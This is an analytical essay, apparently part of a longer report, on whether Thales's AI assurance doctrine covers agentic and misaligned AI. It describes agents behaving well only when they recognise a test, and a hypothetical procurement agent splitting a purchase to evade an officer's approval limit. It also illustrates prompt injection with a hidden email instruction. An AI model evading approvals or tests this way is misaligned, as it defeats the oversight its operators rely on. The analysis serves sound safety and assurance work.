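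Language models don't offer this. Thales is exploring a technique called ReACT ("reasoning and acting"), in which a language model writes out its reasoning and may then act on it. An officer can read the reasoning, but the same model generated it, and nothing guarantees that the action followed from it. The reasoning may be persuasive in the same way as the answer about the elephant's egg.

Thales also has a method for traceability, at least for training. It has engineers record where each piece of data came from and how they changed it, and label each version. These records should show which pictures were used to train the detector on a particular aircraft. An agent needs a different record, because an investigator would want to know every file it opened and every command it sent.

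Thales uses strong language on oversight. *Securing the backbone* (2025), which deals with teams of people and machines, makes "Meaningful Human Control" central, so that people remain responsible for decisions up to and including the use of lethal force. Thales's June 2026 paper names three arrangements: a person in the loop, a person on the loop (who supervises and can step in) and a person in command. It gives no rule for choosing among them, and the ISO guidance it cites on human oversight was still under development. The paper's definition also requires an AI system to remain under human control "or" cause no adverse effects. Read literally, this would exempt a harmless system from human control altogether, though it may just be loose drafting.

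Legal compliance works as a method only where a law applies, and the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems. Energy use is the easiest of the five to check, because a buyer could measure it with a power meter. Thales reduces it by shrinking models and by adapting existing models to new tasks instead of training new ones from scratch. The 2024 position paper describes these techniques but does not give energy savings for any product.

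### What the word "only" forbids

None of the five additions mentions an AI system that pursues the wrong aims. The best argument that the doctrine covers such a system is that it requires validity, which Thales's web article on trustworthy AI describes as fulfilling the mission completely, "without exceeding it".

An agent isn't valid if it hides a mistake from its operator, copies itself to another server, or behaves well because it has recognised a test, since nobody asked it to do any of these things. The doctrine's foremost principle would then forbid misaligned behaviour, although the doctrine doesn't use that word.

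Other passages in the June paper support this reading. Thales adopts the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so the paper covers aims that nobody wrote down. The paper also covers general-purpose models. It quotes the European Commission's expert group, which wrote that safety measures should depend on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities, and that developers should test the measures in advance where they can foresee particularly high risks.

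The word "only" sets a good goal for engineers, but meeting it is hard to demonstrate with the "objective evidence" that Thales also requires. Engineers can show that a system does all of its job by testing each requirement, but showing that it does only its job means ruling out everything that isn't in the requirements.

Aviation engineers have a way to check conventional software for unintended functions. They run the tests they derived from the requirements and then look for lines of code that never ran. An unused line means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for. But an image passes through practically the whole of a neural network, so after one picture of a tank the check would find almost nothing unused, whatever else the network had learned to do.

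### When the requirement is wrong

Engineers can also build exactly what the requirements specify and still get the wrong thing. Validation should prevent this, but according to the Thales engineering paper, engineers validate a learned component's requirements mainly by reviewing them and tracing them to the requirements one level up. Reviewers can find contradictions that way, but a mistake at the top level will pass down through every level below.

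One of Thales's own techniques shows how this could happen. To save bandwidth, a camera can use AI to sort an image into regions, send the important ones in detail and compress the rest heavily. In one of the company's examples, cars, people and buildings are compressed only lightly. If the software mistakes a tank under branches for vegetation, it will compress that part of the image until the tank is a smudge. The software would still have met the requirement to preserve cars, people and buildings. The officer receiving the image can't correct the error by looking more closely, because the camera never sent the detail. Thales lets users choose how much detail to keep according to how critical the information is, but a user would have to suspect that the vegetation mattered before asking for more detail there.

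This risk is larger in reinforcement learning. In its position paper, Thales says the method requires a function that evaluates each solution, such as points in a game. The score then replaces the requirement, so search drones that earn points only for covering ground would score well by ignoring a recall.

### When a model behaves differently under test

The engineering method depends on tests predicting how a system will behave in service, and they stop doing so reliably when an agent can recognise them. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut unless it recognises that it is being tested, and engineers run 300 trials that each offer the shortcut. If the agent mistakes one test in 100 for real service, the chance that it passes all 300 trials is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the engineers will probably catch it. If it mistakes only one in 10,000, that chance rises to 97%. If it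 recognises every test, even a million trials would not reveal the shortcut.

For this fault, the realism of the tests matters more than their number. The engineering paper's list of verification activities includes simulation, scenarios, unusual cases, analysis of how the model reaches its results, and coverage of the operational design domain, but no check on whether the model can tell a simulator from a deployment. Thales works on the "reality gap", the difference between a simulator and the world, because a large gap makes training less useful. Any difference that remains could also let the model recognise a test.

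The backdoor detector in the Thales red team's Battle Box may be the nearest thing to a suitable tool. An agent that misbehaves only in service is a bit like a model with a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by signs that the situation is real. But that trigger is much vaguer than a yellow square on a turret, and Thales doesn't claim that its detector would find it.

None of this applies to the tank recogniser, which isn't an agent.

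### Generative AI at Thales: from rules to commands

The position paper describes two generative projects, and the old methods fit one much better than the other. In GenAI4SOC, a language model writes detection rules for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. The model may be opaque, but the rules it writes are short, and an analyst can read each one and run it on last month's recorded traffic. If a rule flags 4,000 harmless logins, the analyst can throw it away. A strange goal in the model would matter little, as long as someone actually checks the rules.

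In GenAI4MCS, Thales connects language models to agents, business software and cybersecurity measures to create "future autonomous and adaptive" assistants for command systems. In the company's diagram, software first adds operational data to the user's question, a step called grounding. The language model then answers and can also query other Thales tools. A second grounding step processes the result, which may include commands to applications.

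Grounding is a sensible defence against invented facts. If an officer asks which patrols can reach a bridge by noon, the assistant should work from the patrols' recorded positions rather than whatever sounds plausible. But grounding does little to prevent bad actions based on correct facts. For that, Thales promises to define the framework that regulates access to sensitive data and "authorised actions" wherever people and machines work together. Such a permission system is probably the paper's most useful safeguard for agents, though Thales describes it only in outline.

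Thales also reported more than a hundred experiments with generative AI in 2024. They covered uses such as marketing, legal work, code and document search, so the number doesn't show how many involved agents.

### Orders in plain language

By June 2026 agents had become part of Thales's design for command posts. In the command-post paper, an officer can type "alert me if enemy units maneuver", and an agent scans the available sources and sends alerts. Thales wants agents dedicated to the various command functions, and writes that AI "remains an assistant".

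The officer's sentence is a requirement that nobody has verified. For example, it leaves open whether a fuel lorry that moves 200 metres counts as a manoeuvre. In the engineering method, people would settle such questions on paper before collecting any data, but here the agent interprets the requirement a second after the officer writes it. Thales could and should test the agent on thousands of sample orders, but the next order may be unlike any of them.

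This agent only reads and sends alerts, so the consequences of a misunderstanding are mild: too many alerts or too few. The risk grows when the same kind of order leads to actions, and the industry is moving in that direction. Airbus (2026) describes its ultimate goal as a "mesh" of agents at every level of the armed forces, in which a commander types a task and agents on different platforms work together to carry it out.

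Thales is also buying in some of this technology, including the agents for the Canadian navy, which will come from its agreement with Cohere. The W-shaped procedure begins with the developer choosing the training data and checking its quality. A company that builds on another company's finished language model has to skip much of that, and can't trace a behaviour back to the text that caused it.

### "Aligned with human intent"

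Kalina Genet, Edouard Roger and Clément Engel come closest to the vocabulary of alignment research in the conclusion of the June paper. They describe a new challenge from agents that carry out complex tasks autonomously and interact with other systems. They write that such systems need more supervision to ensure that their actions "remain aligned with human intent and societal values".

They attach no method, test or team to this sentence before turning to how designers and users should share responsibility. The engineering paper, published five months earlier, doesn't either, and it mentions agentic AI only in a footnote listing kinds of AI. cortAIx Labs may have published research on controlling agents elsewhere, or may be doing it without publishing, but the doctrine doesn't cite any. The CSIA programme on hybrid and generative AI is one place where such a method could develop.

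Thales's British branch went further in August 2026 with *Trusted AI for the Integrated Force* (2026), a response to the UK's Defence Investment Plan. It writes that once AI begins to act, "the assurance question changes fundamentally". Accuracy is no longer enough, because an army also needs to know whether it can control, constrain and monitor the system's behaviour. This is the broadest definition in any of the Thales papers cited here.

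The paper recommends that the Ministry of Defence set up a control framework for agents. It would cover which actions and tools an agent may use, when a person must approve a step, and when the agent must escalate a decision. It would also include sandboxing (running the agent where it can't affect anything real), behavioural tests, audit trails and a kill switch. An alignment researcher would recognise most of this list. But the paper is advising a customer, not describing what Thales does, and it gives no pass mark for the behavioural tests.

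Some of the items are also harder to provide in war. A kill switch works only if the order to stop arrives, and an enemy may be jamming the link. Engineers could instead make each drone stop unless it receives fresh permission every minute, but then the enemy could stop the whole swarm by jamming it. Somebody has to choose which risk to accept, and the choice should probably differ between drones that take pictures and drones that carry explosives.

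In the British paper, however, Thales also wants "minimum viable assurance" that lets armed forces field AI quickly, and joint teams of operators, engineers and regulators that make assurance "a delivery accelerator rather than a late-stage blocker". Early testing is better than late testing, but if a behavioural test shows that an agent deceives its operator, assurance ought to block delivery, however late it is.

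### What would the doctrine catch?

Suppose a navy assigns an AI agent to get spare parts to a frigate on time. The agent may read maintenance records, message suppliers and order parts, but any order above €10,000 needs an officer's approval. The frigate needs a pump that costs €18,000, and the approving officer is on leave until Monday. The agent finds that the supplier sells the pump in two halves for €9,000 each, and places two orders, neither of which needs approval.

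The permission system registers two orders within the limit. A monitor that compares conditions with the operational design domain detects nothing unusual about the ship, supplier or prices. Grounding works because the part numbers are right. If asked for an explanation, the agent can truthfully answer that the frigate needed the pump by Friday. The defences against attackers detect nothing because nobody attacked the system.

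The audit trail would contain both orders, and an attentive clerk might notice them the following week. A behavioural test would have caught the problem if the testers had included an urgent part above the limit and an absent officer. Testers may well think of that case, but thinking of every case is much harder. An agent that takes six steps with 12 tools has 12<sup>6</sup>, or nearly three million, possible sequences of tools, not counting the different inputs it could give each one.

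The doctrine would do better against a cruder breach. If the agent tried to log in as the officer, ordinary security controls would stop it, since they require the password whoever is trying. Permission rules take much less work than behavioural tests, because engineers make 12 decisions about tools instead of three million about sequences, but the rules fail when each step is allowed and the combination isn't.

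The agent is plainly invalid under the word "only" in the definition, because it wasn't supposed to get round the approval rule, but nobody had written that down in a form that a test could check. After the incident, engineers would add a limit on total spending per repair, which would help, but the agent could still get round it by renting the pump. The doctrine can catch an agent breaking a rule that has been written down. Under the June paper, actions should also stay aligned with the intent behind the rule, but Thales has so far published no test for that.

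### The October 2026 framework

Thales's main response to frontier models, the most capable AI models, came from its cybersecurity business. On 1 October 2026 it presented a framework for protecting critical organisations, such as those that run essential services, from attacks that use these models. In the announcement, *Thales Unveils a Global Framework to Protect Critical Organisations* (2026), the company says the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain valid but defenders now have to apply them at machine speed.

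An attacker has to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and run the attack. Frontier models can shorten each step, according to Mchunu's (2026) report from the launch, *How Thales Wants Critical Organisations to Meet AI-Driven Cyberattacks*. A defender who took two weeks to install a security update ran a modest risk when attackers needed a month to exploit the flaw. If attackers need only a day, the organisation is exposed for 13 days.

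In the framework, advanced AI is therefore mainly an outside threat and a tool for defenders. Thales comes closest to recognising a risk in the tool itself when it requires that people keep their judgement over the decisions that matter. That requirement is hard to reconcile with responding at machine speed. If an intruder reaches a new computer every two minutes and an analyst needs ten minutes to approve a response, the intruder gains five computers in the meantime. But software that can disconnect computers without approval can also cut off a hospital's patient records because of a false alarm. A defensive agent needs wide access and the power to act, and both would make a misaligned agent dangerous.

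Thales takes the same outside view in its AI Security Fabric, a product for companies that use chatbots and agents. It protects these systems while they run against threats such as data leaks, model tampering, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read. For example, an email might contain a line in white text that tells an agent to forward the whole mailbox. Some of this protection could also help when there is no attacker. A filter that stops secret files from leaving should work whether someone tricked the agent into sending them or the agent sent them because that was convenient.

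The headline of a Thales release on a 2026 survey, *AI The New Insider Threat Facing Organizations*, goes further towards treating AI as a risk in itself. An insider threat is normally an employee with legitimate access who does harm, deliberately or not. The headline is not a statement of doctrine, and it advertises research that Thales commissioned from S&P Global. Still, an AI agent is more like an insider than a hacker, because it already has legitimate access.

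### What the company's leaders have said

Marko Erman gave the most direct statement on AI as a threat to humanity in 2019, when he rejected the idea, arguing that a machine could not develop its own plan. Seven years later, Thales's British branch writes that agents "will reason, plan, use tools" and increasingly take action. Erman could fairly answer that an agent's plan isn't its own, since someone else gave it the goal. But the agent that bought half a pump twice was also pursuing its owner's goal. His conclusion may still be right, but his argument now needs a different premise.

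More recently, at the Singapore briefing, he predicted that "nobody will talk about AI in 30 years because it will be everywhere", according to Computer Weekly, which compares this with electricity in household appliances. On that view, AI is a component that should be specified and tested.

At the October launch, Patrice Caine called the acceleration of cyberattacks "frightening" and argued that defenders must use AI too. This account comes from Mchunu's personal blog, so the wording deserves some caution. The danger Caine described comes from attackers, including states, just as his earlier warnings about killer robots concerned what people might choose to delegate to machines. Thomas Delavallade did associate a danger with "increasingly capable AI agents", but it was automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

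David Sadek has spoken about validating AI, the red team and hybrid AI. The published description of his podcast for Thales, which is only a summary, covers hybrid AI, keeping people in the decision loop and the TrUE label.

In these statements, Erman, Caine, Delavallade and Sadek don't discuss general AI, meaning a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Only Erman, in 2019, addresses people losing control of AI or human extinction. Their silence doesn't show what they think about these subjects, since they were speaking mostly about products, engineering and security and may not have been asked.

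### Two readings of the narrow definition

The definition may be narrow because the products are. Thales mostly builds components with a fixed job, such as marking tanks, filtering birds out of a radar picture or matching fingerprints. A tank recogniser has no goals of its own, so its engineers would gain nothing from a chapter on loss of control, and might lose time they should spend on pictures of camouflaged tanks. Thales also has a point when it insists that trust needs evidence. A company should be able to give its detector's miss rate before it promises to prevent extinction.

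The narrow definition also prevents some of the wider problems, because engineers who have to describe a component's job and conditions before building it tend to build small components with limited powers. A system with three outputs and no network connection has few ways to behave unexpectedly. This may be the best safety argument for the old method, and Thales could emphasise it more.

The other reading is that the definition fails when a general model is part of a command system, because such a model has no single job. Officers type its requirements in sentences, another company trains it, and it has too many possible actions to test. The engineering paper's steps would still produce a file of evidence about it, which might look much like the file for a recogniser but would prove far less.

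Thales can answer that the assistant only proposes and people decide. That helps a good deal, since a bad proposal does nothing until someone accepts it. But an assistant that narrows thousands of possible plans to three has already made most of the choice, and an officer who sees only those three won't know if it left out a plan they would have preferred.

Both readings can be correct, for different products. The second fits better the more a system can do without a person checking each step, and the more its instructions come from users rather than engineers. The first clearly fits TALIOS, and it also fits GenAI4SOC as long as analysts test its rules. The second fits, or comes close to fitting, GenAI4MCS and the agents in the command-post paper. For these systems, Thales's doctrine has a principle but no procedure.

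Thales could deal with the most urgent part of this without a theory of machine intentions. For each agent, it could publish a list of actions the agent is technically unable to take, and have the red team spend a fixed number of days trying to make the agent produce a forbidden result through permitted steps. It already employs people who do this to chatbots, but it hasn't published the result of doing it to an agent of its own.

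The table sets the main hazards against the doctrine. Unpublished work, or research papers outside the doctrine, may fill some of the gaps.

| Hazard | What the doctrine requires | Method Thales describes | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the conditions that engineers described | Validity | Tests on new data, repeated on the final hardware | No miss rates for defence products in the June catalogue |
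| Conditions change in service | Robustness | Operational design domain, runtime assurance, retraining | No results from a named product |
| An attacker corrupts data or alters inputs | Security | Red-team attacks, Battle Box | The 2023 challenge, on a DGA model |
| An explanation misleads the user | Understandable AI | Influence scores in MYRIAD, work on explaining object detection | MYRIAD's use in an exercise, without an error rate for explanations |
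| Operators stop checking | Human oversight | Display studies with crews | No measurement of how checking declines |
| The requirement is wrong | Validity for the intended use | Review against higher-level requirements | None |
| An agent reaches a forbidden result through permitted steps | "Only" its job; actions aligned with human intent | Limits on data and actions, in outline; a control framework recommended to the UK | None |
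| A model behaves well only under test | "Only" its job, by implication | None in the engineering paper | None |
| An outsider attacks with a frontier model | Security | The October 2026 framework | The launch announcement |
| People lose control of a general AI | Human oversight, in general terms | None in the engineering paper | None |
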